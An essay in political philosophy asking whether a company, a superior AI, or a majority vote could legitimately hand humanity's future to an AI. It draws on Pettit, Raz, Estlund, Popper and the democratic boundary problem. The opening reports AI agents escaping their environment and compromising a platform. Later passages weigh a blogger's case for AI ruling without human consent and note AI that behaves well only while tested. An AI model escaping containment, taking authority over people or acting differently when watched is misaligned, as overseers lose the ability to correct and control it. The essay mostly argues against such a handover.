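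Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. By then, OpenAI had paused parts of its own development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Amodei called for a speed limit on AI development on the same day that Altman proposed limits on capability. Amodei also said that Anthropic was delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are short, but they show that a leading company can slow down without waiting for its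 rivals.

Even where the factual claim is true, it doesn't give anyone a right to act. A man who takes a television from a shop because looters will soon empty it anyway has still taken something that isn't his. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a more sympathetic case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a weapons laboratory that he thinks should not exist. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought George could refuse, but many readers think he should accept and work slowly. If they are right, George can be justified in taking the job because someone worse would otherwise do it, but that would not give him authority over the people the weapons might kill.

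A company might build superintelligence first to keep a reckless rival from imposing a future on everyone. Once it has stopped the rival, the emergency is over, and the company should return the decision about the future to other people. If it instead gives its own AI lasting authority, it too imposes a future on everyone, though perhaps with a better AI.

### Unchecked power, used well

Even if a company did all this with the best of motives and its AI treated everyone kindly, people would still have a complaint on the republican view of freedom (unrelated to the American party). Philip Pettit, whose idea of domination rests on this view, gives the example of a slave whose master never interferes with him. The slave may live much as he likes, but only because the master lets him. He has reason to flatter the master and watch his moods, and he can't stop the master from interfering if those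 moods change. Pettit thinks this dependence makes the slave unfree, however long the kindness lasts.

The complaint applies to developers before any handover. If a company could choose the aims of an AI that was going to direct everyone's future, the rest of humanity would depend on its goodwill as the slave depends on his master's. Asking the public for suggestions would not change that. Lovely describes how Anthropic and a nonprofit brought together about 1,000 Americans to help revise the document that sets out Claude's values, but points out that companies decide whether and how to use such advice. Pettit requires that people be able to contest a decision effectively, so he would not be satisfied if they consented once and lost all control afterwards.

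Critics of Pettit, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Your neighbours could band together and rob you, but they almost certainly won't, and it would be odd to call you their subject. By this reasoning, if an AI company were just as unlikely to mistreat anyone, its power would be no worse than theirs. But the comparison makes the company's power look more benign than it is, because the neighbours would have to persuade each other and worry about the police.

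Ball argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, which gave ordinary people some power over them even where they had no vote. If AI can fight, administer and produce revenue, rulers may no longer need that cooperation. He thinks people could then lose power even if they kept voting. A company with the same technology would need other people even less, since it doesn't hold elections.

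Putting a government in charge would therefore answer the complaint only if people could still control the government. Lovely reports that Amodei made a similar point to CBS in September 2026, saying that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. Amodei said he would prefer some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he thought would take years. Lovely notes that he has also written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027.

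## Whether better judgement gives AI a right to rule

Even if no company has the right to put an AI in charge of everyone, the AI might have its own claim to rule. The argument is that political power is only a means to good decisions, and that a sufficiently advanced and well-intentioned AI would make better decisions than any human government, so it may rule whether or not people consent. Plato made a similar argument for rule by philosophers. In the *Republic*, he compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none has learned to navigate.

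### The case for better rulers

Scott Alexander's essay "Against Against Handover" (October 2026) treats the state as a service provider. If that is all a state is, people have little reason to keep a worse provider just because humans run it. Teslo quotes him as saying he would rather let the AI in his "God" scenario "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was aligned. But even an excellent provider has no right to anyone's custom, as Simmons said of businesses.

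Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, makes a longer case for handing the future to AI. He is a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger and wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He expects AI to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. He argues that evolution shaped humans without regard for morality, whereas developers can aim for compassion and honesty from the start. Superintelligent systems could also make decisions that are too difficult for people or too urgent for them to discuss. He adds that practically every past society committed grave moral errors, such as oppression and needless war, and that it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. He therefore wants AI systems to keep revising their moral views so that they don't preserve this century's errors.

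If an AI only advised people, Bentham's Bulldog expects they would ignore the advice when it matters most. People who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and he doubts people would do much about the suffering of wild animals because an AI told them to. The errors that remain will tend to be the ones people are least willing to correct. He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

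He would not hand power to today's systems, and sets six conditions for doing so. There should be strong evidence that the AI is aligned, either from a consistent record of behaving well when it could have misbehaved or from researchers' examination of its inner workings. It should be good at philosophy, which people could test with benchmarks or by asking professional philosophers whether it outdoes the best humans. It should be willing to change its values in light of new evidence, but coherent enough to change them only for good reasons. It should be immensely more intelligent than people before it takes over most decisions. Finally, it should have proved itself in less important work, such as running a company, and then in a period when people made the major decisions mostly in consultation with it.

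All six conditions concern how good the AI is, so an AI could meet them all while most of humanity objected. Bentham's Bulldog hopes that people will come to accept AI rule, perhaps by striking deals or by noticing how often humans go wrong, but he doesn't make their agreement a condition.

### Authority as a service

The philosopher Joseph Raz made the idea of government as a service more precise in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his "service conception", the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other person would act more in line with the reasons she already has by following instructions than by relying on her own judgement. A driver, for instance, has reason to avoid flooded roads, and a police officer with a radio knows where they are, so she should follow his directions instead of weighing them alongside her other reasons.

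Raz thought a government's authority could differ from person to person. A government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on drug safety, because she knows more about drugs than it does. No one would know more than a superintelligent AI about any subject, so it might seem to have authority over everyone on every subject.

But Raz placed two limits on authority, which he discussed together in "The Problem of Authority" (2006). First, on some matters it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is a plausible example, and humanity's direction might be another. Second, people must be able to know that an authority passes the test, because otherwise they cannot reliably follow it. So an AI that judged better than everyone but could not show this would not yet have authority over them.

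The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that Raz's test doesn't establish a right to command. An investor who ignores a brilliant financial adviser may be foolish, but she doesn't wrong the adviser. This seems right, so Raz's test is a better guide to whom people should follow than to who may give orders.

Richard Arneson's "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004) supports AI rule more directly. Arneson, an American philosopher, points out that a vote is a share of power over other people. He argues that nobody has a basic right to such power, and that people should have it only where this leads to the best results. On this view, democracy is legitimate only if it does better than every feasible alternative. Arneson thought democracy generally met this test in modern conditions, but a good enough AI could change that.

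One alternative to AI rule is for people to govern with AI advice. Mowshowitz reports that Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Barak expects this to fail on the present course. According to Mowshowitz, it would require a limit on the rate of progress, and Barak has no good way to set one. If nobody can make such an arrangement work, Arneson's view favours AI rule much more strongly.

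Even if good results entitle an AI to govern, they would not justify permanent rule, because the AI would lose that right as soon as something else, including a wiser human government, would govern better. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that a good AI would step aside, but people would have no way to make it do so, and an argument from results gives them a strong reason to want that power.

### Correct, but not the boss

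In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. To anyone who claims it does, he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund argues that nobody has authority over another person without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. Some objections don't count, such as a racist's objection to sharing power with other races. But a point of view can be qualified and still mistaken, so a justification may fail this test even if it is true. Even if God does guide the pope, for example, reasonable Muslims and atheists could deny it, so that guidance would not entitle him to govern them.

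The same test counts against rule by educated people. Mill wanted to give them extra votes. Estlund replies that educated people may share biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good, and a reasonable person can suspect this even without naming the biases. Democracy avoids the problem because it doesn't require citizens to agree about who among them is wiser. It must still tend to make good decisions, because otherwise tossing a coin would do just as well. Estlund compares it to a jury trial, whose verdict can bind people even when it is wrong, because the procedure is reasonably reliable and everyone can accept it.

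One advantage of AI rule over rule by a human elite is that it would not place any citizen above another. But people built the AI and chose what to reward during its training, so anyone who suspects them of bias can suspect the AI too. Bentham's Bulldog's case also relies on disputed claims about moral truth, the value of creating more happy lives, and whether digital minds can feel. Many sane and decent people reject at least one of these claims, and on Estlund's test they could block the case even if he was right about everything.

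A defender of AI rule can ask who decides which points of view are qualified. If the standard is low, anarchists could block democracy too, and if it is high, it might exclude almost everyone who disagrees with the AI. Estlund doesn't give a complete list of qualified points of view, which is a weakness. But if disagreeing with the ruler were enough to disqualify someone, any ruler could pass the test.

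In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that an incompetent electorate wrongs the people it governs, much as a jury that ignores the evidence wrongs the defendant. By this reasoning, if AI made every human government look incompetent, people might have a complaint about being governed by humans. But a defendant's right to a competent jury doesn't entitle the country's best legal mind to decide her case. Similarly, an incompetent ruler can lose the right to govern without that right passing to whoever is most competent.

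### Checking an AI's values

Teslo thinks it is unclear how people could ever determine that an AI was benevolent. People can test some kinds of judgement without having the skill themselves. Someone who cannot forecast floods can still check whether the predicted floods came. Magnus Carlsen's superiority at chess is obvious because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. There is no comparable test of who was right about how much freedom to give up for safety.

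Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that people cannot seem to verify ethics as they can many other subjects, but thinks there is a decent chance of eventually building AI that can solve every difficult ethical question. Professional philosophers could certainly tell whether its arguments were clear and original, but they would find it harder to tell whether its conclusions were true because, as he says, they have not agreed on the answers. He also wants the AI to hold some moral views that people don't, and agreement with people could not test those views. Once people had enough assurance of the AI's philosophical skill, he would ask it whether it had discovered objective moral truths, but they would have to get that assurance without taking the AI's word for it.

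Researchers could partly test an AI's values by training it only on writing from before 1700 and seeing whether it came to condemn slavery. Success would be impressive, but it would show only that the AI could reach a conclusion that people now accept. Running a company well would be even weaker evidence of an AI's values, because the owners have usually decided most of what they want from the company.

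Bentham's Bulldog says that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. Their survival would be good evidence that the AI didn't want to kill them, but much weaker evidence that it was right when it overruled them about wild animals.

If an AI's only claim to rule is that it judges better, then people need good evidence that it does. People elect human leaders without verifying their values to this standard, but an elected leader doesn't claim power on the ground of being wiser than everyone else.

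Past rulers have claimed that their better judgement gave them a right to rule, and have judged that claim themselves. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was legitimate for governing "barbarians", provided that it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. The British decided that Indians were unfit to govern themselves and that British rule was improving them. An AI might really have the superiority that the British only imagined they had, but the people it ruled would need some way to tell whether it did.

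### Reasons that people cannot follow

Suppose an AI has somehow proved its good judgement and now closes a port. It tells the dockers that keeping the port open would lead to disaster through a chain of events that no human could follow. Many philosophers influenced by John Rawls hold that governments must justify their use of force with reasons that citizens could reasonably accept. The AI has told the dockers its conclusion and assured them that there are reasons for it, but they cannot follow those reasons.

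This need not make the decision illegitimate. English juries don't explain their verdicts, and few patients could follow the research behind their treatment. Estlund's test likewise applies to the arrangement as a whole, so people who could not follow an AI's reasoning in each case might still accept its authority because of a long record that anyone can understand, such as preventing every flood for thirty years.

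A record of this kind helps only where people agree on the aim. If the dockers wanted to avoid the disaster as much as the AI did, its record would give them a good reason to trust it. If they thought keeping their town alive was worth the danger, the AI's skill at predicting disasters would not settle the disagreement. The AI might have a better argument about that too, but it could change their minds for good reasons only if they could understand it. A simplified version might persuade them, but they could not tell whether it was faithful to the original.

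Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require AI systems from several leading companies to agree on a plan, while human and AI investigators checked for collusion. This would make it harder for one company to impose its own values. It would help less against errors that all the systems shared, which are likely if they learned from much the same text. People would also still rely on AI systems to check each other.

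John Danaher raised a similar problem about much simpler systems in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). He used Estlund's work to argue that governments undermine their legitimacy when they rely on algorithms to make decisions that people cannot understand or take part in. He doubted that either resisting such systems or adapting to them would fully solve the problem. The problem would be far worse under an AI ruler whose reasoning even experts could not follow.

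### Rulers who cannot be voted out

Bentham's Bulldog answers the charge that a handover would disenfranchise people by arguing that representative democracy is already a kind of handover. Voters leave nearly every decision to politicians, who often know more about the subject. He adds that most people see nothing wrong in denying children the vote, and that nobody thinks people ignorant of cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. He thinks democratic participation is plausibly valuable only for its results.

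Voters can remove their representatives, however, and courts and newspapers can constrain them between elections. This matters most when voters know less than the people they elect. Someone who doesn't understand monetary policy can still notice that she can no longer afford her rent, and she can vote on that basis without first having to convince an economist.

Some officials are harder to remove. Federal judges in the United States serve for life, and central bankers set interest rates without asking voters. But Congress can impeach a judge, and legislatures can rewrite the laws that govern central banks. Children are also a poor comparison because they grow up. Their parents' authority is supposed to prepare them to do without it, while people under a superintelligent AI would probably fall further behind the AI every year.

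Bentham's Bulldog would ideally make an early handover reversible through a legal process, such as a constitutional convention, that let humans take back control. If that process worked even when the AI disagreed, the arrangement would be delegation, and his comparison with elected representatives would be much fairer. But it would also let people override a wiser ruler, which he objects to in the case of the chess amateur. If the process worked only with the AI's cooperation, the arrangement would still be a handover.

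His other answers don't depend on elections. He argues that people could keep control of the solar system while AI directed the use of more distant resources, and that continued human rule might disenfranchise vast numbers of conscious digital minds. He estimates that putting AI in charge would, in expectation, greatly benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say. This assumes that such minds will exist in enormous numbers and that AI is more likely than people to consider their interests. If he is right, the benefits might be large enough to override people's claims, but as with the beekeeper, that would not make the AI their rightful ruler. Laws protecting digital minds might secure many of the same benefits without a handover.

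### Directing one's own future

Some people would refuse even a ruler whose judgement was better than theirs in every way. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) says of plans for such a ruler, "I do not consent." He thinks that every person, group and AI is a coalition of conflicting wills, so none can be perfectly aligned even with itself. He concludes that no single power could be trusted with authority over everyone, and that any permanent peace would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

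If this argument is only about imperfect alignment, it also counts against human governments, which are imperfectly aligned too. It is stronger as an argument about permanence, because people who lose out under a human government can usually organise and try again.

Zhou also has an objection that would hold even if the AI made no mistakes. He thinks the only future worth building is one that lets people perfect themselves, not one in which something else claims to solve all their problems. Mill had a similar worry about good despots in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He imagined a ruler of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people", and thought that people with no part in public decisions would largely stop thinking about them.

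A fair reply is that most people have very little influence now and many hardly think about politics. Under a benevolent AI, they could still run a football club, raise children or learn Greek. Alexander would apparently give up humanity's self-direction for a good enough ruler, and that isn't irrational. But Zhou would not, and neither can make the choice for the other.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if it is wrong to deprive people of control, an AI that reasons about morality better than they do will probably realise this and leave them free to arrange their own affairs. It might, but people could ask a wise AI whether it ought to rule before giving it any power. If they hand over power first, they will get it back only if the AI is as good as they hoped.

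## Who would have to be asked

When people disagree about their common future, as Zhou and Alexander do, the usual answer is to hold a vote. A vote on a handover would need a list of voters, but the voters cannot draw it up themselves, because until the list exists nobody knows who the voters are.

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of who should get a vote, which Frederick Whelan later called the boundary problem. Arrhenius (2018) explains in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that a preliminary vote on who may vote doesn't help, because someone would have to decide who takes part in that vote too, and so on without end. He gives the example of the Good Friday Agreement, which went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while people in Great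 Britain were represented only by their government. An old-style unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, and an Irish nationalist would have called that electorate arbitrary, though both could have been sincere democrats.

The choice of electorate could easily decide the result. Suppose 60 percent of Americans favoured a handover and 70 percent of everyone else opposed it. The handover would pass in an American referendum but lose a worldwide one by more than two to one.

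Whelan concluded that democratic theory could not solve the problem. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had gone further and let every people define itself however it liked. Dahl replied that Britain would then arguably have been a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that Whelan's conclusion follows only if democracy is just a procedure. Song thinks democracy also rests on values, above all people's equality, and that these can help determine who should vote. This seems right, because even though a vote cannot decide who gets to take part in it, people can still give reasons for and against including someone.

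### Everyone affected, everyone ruled, or one people

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Goodin (2007) points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that the principle is circular if it covers only the people a decision actually affects, because who they are depends on how the vote goes. A handover to AI would affect everybody if voters approved it, but perhaps hardly anyone if they rejected it and life continued as before. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. He accepts that this would ideally mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

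Asking everyone is hopelessly impractical for most decisions, and Goodin falls back on international law that would compensate outsiders for harm. Asking everyone makes more sense for a handover to AI, because the decision really would affect everyone. Compensation would be a poor substitute, because people could collect it afterwards only if the AI let them.

David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, doubts that being affected by a decision is enough to entitle someone to a vote. In *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022), he points out that job applicants have a great deal at stake in an appointment but don't get seats on the selection committee, which owes them fair consideration. Rejected applicants can apply elsewhere, though, so the comparison would be weaker if a government used it to argue that it owed foreigners only fair consideration before a handover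 to AI. The foreigners would lose their own say in the future, and fair consideration would not give it back.

A narrower principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision subjects to coercion. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) bases this principle on personal autonomy. Coercion puts one person under another's will, so whoever uses it owes her a justification. On the democratic view, she must be able to take part in deciding how the power is used, even if someone else can argue well on her behalf. Abizadeh applies this to border controls, which states enforce against foreigners with police dogs, prisons and deportation. He concludes that the electorate is in principle unbounded.

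An AI with lasting authority over humanity would presumably have force behind it everywhere, so this principle also gives everyone a say. Miller thinks subjection counts only when it shapes a person's life. American law criminalizes some things that foreigners do abroad, for example, but most foreigners never notice, and he doesn't think this entitles them to vote in American elections. People under an AI ruler would meet even his stricter test. The principle gives less guidance on a replacement that affected many people without coercing anyone, such as a last generation freely choosing to have no children.

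Miller would often leave decisions to existing peoples, each in its own state. He argues that their members' interests tend to be interlinked, so the same group need not lose every time, and that members have enough solidarity to accept results they dislike. Song similarly argues that the other two principles would make electorates too large and unstable for people to take part as equals. In another paper in Bowman's volume, Goodin replies that voting with one's neighbours made sense because neighbours affected each other most, but that living nearby is no longer a reliable guide to who affects whom.

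Miller's case for existing states fits a handover badly. He accepts that a single vote will rarely give everyone equal influence, because the majority normally gets its way. Influence becomes more equal over many votes, as those who lose on one issue win on another. A handover would be the last vote on humanity's direction, so the losers would have no later chance to win.

Miller's view also would not let one state decide for the rest. He wants the people who make a decision to match the people and places it applies to. If the United States alone built an AI to direct everyone's future, Americans would be deciding for some eight billion people. They could correct this by giving the others a say or by keeping the AI's authority inside American territory. Miller prefers the second kind of remedy for criminal laws that reach abroad, which he thinks states should generally replace with cooperation.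 A state that could not confine its AI's authority to its own territory would have to get other peoples' agreement or give up the handover.

That agreement might take the form of a treaty, since Miller allows that states can create legitimate international rules by negotiation. But many governments don't represent the people they govern, and a dictator's signature would not show that his subjects had any say. A worldwide vote would avoid that problem, though Song's worries about size would fully apply. A friend of Dahl's in Latin America suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. He would have a serious case if the US government were about to hand everyone's future to AI.

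### Those who cannot answer

About three in ten people are under 18, so even a vote open to every adult on Earth would leave out more than two billion people. Many of them have more at stake than the voters because they would live under the AI for longer. An eight-year-old might do so for eighty years, compared with ten for her grandmother.

Democracies exclude children from voting because children lack the competence to vote, and use age as a rough measure of it. Children normally outgrow this exclusion, but after a handover they would grow up to find that they could no longer change the decision.

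The obvious remedies don't help much. Lowering the voting age to 16 would still leave out most children. Giving parents extra votes would increase the parents' own influence, and although a parent can agree to a child's operation, it is much less clear that he can commit her to a ruler for life. Axel Gosseries, in Bowman's volume, examines giving elderly people's votes less weight and finds the main arguments for it initially plausible but open to serious, perhaps insurmountable, objections. Waiting for today's children to grow up would fail because by then there would be other children. An arrangement that lapsed unless each generation renewed it would give them all a turn, but it would delegate power rather than hand it over permanently.

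A few peoples avoid contact with the rest of the world. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal, have driven visitors away with arrows. Asking for their views would mean forcing contact on them and exposing them to diseases they may have no resistance to. It would be better to leave their island outside the AI's authority, so that they keep what they have now. They would depend on the AI to respect that exemption, but they already depend on the Indian government to forbid outsiders from landing. A handover might therefore change their position less than most people's.

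A handover could greatly help or harm animals' interests, but it would not take authority away from them, because they have never had any over humanity's direction. This is a reason for whoever decides to give them proper consideration, which Miller thinks job applicants also deserve. Arrhenius mentions that proxies could represent beings unable to take part, including animals and children. But if each animal's proxy had a full vote, the proxies for the world's chickens alone would outvote humanity, and whoever appointed them would control the result.

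AI systems might also have interests one day, if they don't already. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, that none has to, and that none should for now. He worries that companies would use such persons to escape blame for what their products do. Legal personality would not settle whether AI systems get a vote, since corporations are legal persons that can own property and sue but don't vote in national elections.

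Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, also writing in Bowman's volume, find that neither the all-affected principle nor its subjection-based rival excludes AI as such. They think an AI would need both politically relevant interests and the ability to act as a political agent, and they are unsure whether any AI will ever have both. An AI that reasoned well but had no experiences might have no interests for a vote to protect. One that could suffer but not understand politics would be more like a small child, who has a claim to protection but isn't able to vote.

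### Voters who can be copied

If some AI systems do qualify, they could come to heavily outnumber humans, because software is quick and cheap to copy as long as there is hardware to run it (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*). Ordinary democratic principles would then entitle them to political control, including control over taxes and property.

AI copies eligible to vote could quickly outnumber humans. If one million copies doubled in number every month, there would be about 8.2 billion after 13 months, more than the world's eight billion humans. Starting with a thousand copies would delay this by only ten months. The copies might not need a majority to decide the vote. If all eight billion humans could vote and split 60 to 40 against a handover, the margin would be 1.6 billion votes. Starting from one million, copies that all voted in favour could overturn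 it after 11 months. Shortages of chips and electricity would probably slow the doubling, but even at one doubling a year, the copies would outnumber humans in 13 years.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks giving digital minds economic and political rights is one of the more promising ways to hand over power, because they would eventually make nearly all decisions. He considers this fully in keeping with the liberal tradition and compares it to each generation gradually taking over from the last. But a vote on extending the franchise to digital minds would then also be a vote on a handover, whether or not the voters realised it.

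The simplest safeguard is to give digital minds no votes, however many there are. People could still protect them by law. But if digital minds had the same abilities and experiences as humans, they would be excluded because of what they were made of. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans like this would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The worry is greatest for a faithful copy of a human mind, which might remember having voted.

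A less severe option would be to cap digital minds' share of all voting power, for instance at a tenth. With eight billion human voters and 8.2 billion copies, each copy would then have about a ninth of a human vote. A month later, after another doubling, it would have about an eighteenth. Each digital mind would count for less as more of them came to have something at stake. Someone would also have to choose the figure, which brings back the dispute over who may decide.

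Shulman and Bostrom suggest a version in which anyone who duplicated themselves would share a single vote with their duplicates. They expect people would adopt a similar rule for humans if humans could duplicate themselves, so it need not discriminate against digital minds. But the rule works badly when a company does the copying. If a company made a million copies of a digital mind, the original would have only about a millionth of a vote because of what the company did.

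Another possibility is to give a full vote only to digital minds that cause no new copies. This would remove one reason to multiply, which is to win elections. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, and think that any society would soon restrict this. Still, no democracy makes its citizens choose between voting and having children. A company could also easily evade the rule by creating a billion minds that had never copied anything.

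All these rules are about digital minds that already exist. A proposal for AI to replace humanity also concerns which minds should exist. Suppose there is a vote on whether to create ten billion digital minds to take over from humans. For those minds to vote, someone must create them first, and they will probably be glad to have been created. Whoever creates them has in effect chosen the result, even without building them to prefer AI rule. Human parents also create voters, but their children can't vote for about 18 years and often vote differently from their parents.

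A supporter of digital minds could object that a vote without them is biased in the other direction, because it lets those who would lose power decide whether the minds that would take it should exist. This objection has some force, and people not yet born raise a similar difficulty. But a mind that is never created isn't deprived of a vote, while people alive now would effectively lose theirs if someone created enough digital voters to outnumber them. Those who already exist should therefore decide whether to create digital voters on this scale. They could include a few digital minds with a good claim to vote, but not the copies whose creation is at issue.

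## Whether a majority may vote to end its own people

Suppose all of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults vote on a handover to AI, and 60 percent vote yes. This would be a comfortable win in most referendums, but it would overrule 2.3 billion adults, and the world's 2.4 billion children would have no vote. The 3.5 billion people who voted yes would make up about 42 percent of everyone alive.

Governments often take office without majority support, and most people still think the losers should pay their taxes and obey the law. Perhaps a majority can commit humanity to an AI ruler, as it can commit a country to a budget or a war. But the usual reasons for accepting a majority's decision may not cover a vote that ends all later votes or the people themselves.

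### Why losers usually accept the result

Majority rule treats people as equals. If two friends want Thai food and a third wants pizza, choosing pizza would give the third friend's wish more weight than the other two friends' wishes combined. The mathematician Kenneth May made this idea precise in 1952. He proved that with two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie.

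Treating both options alike makes less sense for a handover than for a choice between two candidates for mayor, because people can't take back a handover once they approve it, even though they can reject one and still approve it next year. They would also have an equal vote only on the day of the decision. Afterwards they would be equal only in having no vote, like the subjects of an absolute monarch.

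Equality also doesn't settle what a majority may decide. Two of the three friends may not vote to take the third's kidney. A majority has no right to have an innocent person killed, even if its order covers everyone, including the majority itself. This rules out replacing humanity by killing people, and probably also by forcing them not to have children. It doesn't rule out a handover that people survive, since humanity's direction is a shared matter if anything is.

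Voting also settles disputes peacefully. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1999 that losers accept defeat partly because they expect another chance to win, so they prefer waiting to fighting. A handover would end that chance, so anyone willing to fight would have to do so before the AI took over, and the losing side could recruit from 2.3 billion people. The AI might well keep the peace afterwards, but a conqueror might too, so peace wouldn't show that the losers had accepted the vote.

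Majority rule also prevents the stalemates that, as Hansson pointed out, would follow if everyone had a veto. That is a good reason to let a majority set a budget, because a country has to have a budget. But humanity can manage without handing its future to AI, unless some danger makes a handover unavoidable, so it has less need to let a majority overrule those who refuse.

### Billions of voters and one shared mistake

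A supporter of the vote could argue that so large a majority is probably right. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic version of this argument in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that one of two options really is better, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

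With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the chance that all three are right is about 22 percent, and the chance that exactly two are right is about 43 percent, so the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. With 10,001 voters who are each right only 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If the theorem held for a world referendum, the 2.3 billion people on the losing side would have strong reason to think they were mistaken.

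The theorem works in reverse if voters are right slightly less than half the time. When each is right 49 percent of the time, a majority of 10,001 voters is right only 2 percent of the time. Voters may do no better than chance on this subject. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* asked 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026 to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48 percent. Daily users were far more confident that they understood AI, but averaged only 49 percent. Someone could do badly on this quiz and still judge sensibly whether to trust an AI with power, but the theorem supports a majority's decision only if voters are in fact more likely to be right than wrong.

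Independence is a bigger problem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe it as "notoriously violated", and prove a more modest theorem in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. For example, suppose the public evidence about an AI has a 70 percent chance of being sound and a 30 percent chance of being misleading, perhaps because the AI behaved well only while researchers were testing it. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time if the evidence is sound, but only 40 percent of the time if it is misleading.

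| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 51% of the time, independently | Majority right if all rely on evidence with a 30% chance of being misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 54% |
| 101 | 58% | 69% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 70% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 70% |
| 5.8 billion | Almost 100% | 70% |

A thousand voters judge much better than one, but the next 5.8 billion add nothing, because misleading evidence leads them all to the same mistake. Better information might not help as much as people hope. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that voters' competence and independence are in basic tension. In a vote on AI, for example, people would become better informed largely by reading the same few companies' test results, which would also make their mistakes more alike.

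The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. There may be no correct answer to how much freedom to give up for safety, and if there isn't, even a large majority shows only what most people prefer.

### Voting for a tyrant

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper described a "paradox of democracy": a majority may decide that a tyrant should rule. Someone who believes only in majority rule must then oppose the tyrant, because his rule isn't majority rule, but also accept him, because the majority chose him.

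Popper avoided the paradox by giving a different reason to value democracy, that it lets people remove a government without bloodshed. Someone who values democracy for this reason can consistently refuse to accept a vote that abolishes it, even if the new ruler would be a kind and competent AI, because people would have no way to dismiss the AI.

Some constitutions forbid a majority to abolish rule by the people. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949 after the Nazi dictatorship, bars even a unanimous parliament from passing amendments that would affect certain principles, including human dignity and the principle that all state authority comes from the people. But Article 146 lets the German people replace the Basic Law with a new constitution that they freely adopt, and lawyers disagree about whether the same limits would apply then. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court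 ruled that only the people directly, not their politicians, could decide to give up Germany's sovereignty by joining a European federal state. Germans could still have voted in such a state, however, so the ruling hardly shows that they could choose to be ruled by an AI.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau put the opposing view in *The Social Contract* (1762). He wrote that a people can always change its laws, even the best ones, and that if it chooses to harm itself, nobody has a right to stop it. This view is appealing because the politicians who drafted the Basic Law are dead, and it isn't obvious why they should be able to overrule living Germans. But the same reasoning counts against a handover, since the voters who approved it would be overruling everyone who came later. Rousseau also thought that a people that simply promised to obey would, by that promise, stop being a people.

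In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of power a parliament might have. It might have unlimited power at every moment, in which case it can't take any of that power away from a later parliament. Or it might have the power to bind its successors, which may then inherit less power than it had. If a people had the first kind of power, any handover would be revocable, even one approved as permanent. The second kind would allow a permanent handover, but only by letting one set of voters take control away from all later ones. The first seems closer to the appeal of popular sovereignty, which is that those who live under a government should control it.

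Protecting democracy from voters is also dangerous. In January 1992, the Algerian army feared that an Islamist party would end democracy, so it stopped the election that the party was about to win. Perhaps 150,000 people died in the civil war that followed. Popper's view gives people a reason to reject a handover that a majority has approved, but it doesn't make every way of stopping the majority wise.

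### How Newfoundland gave up self-government

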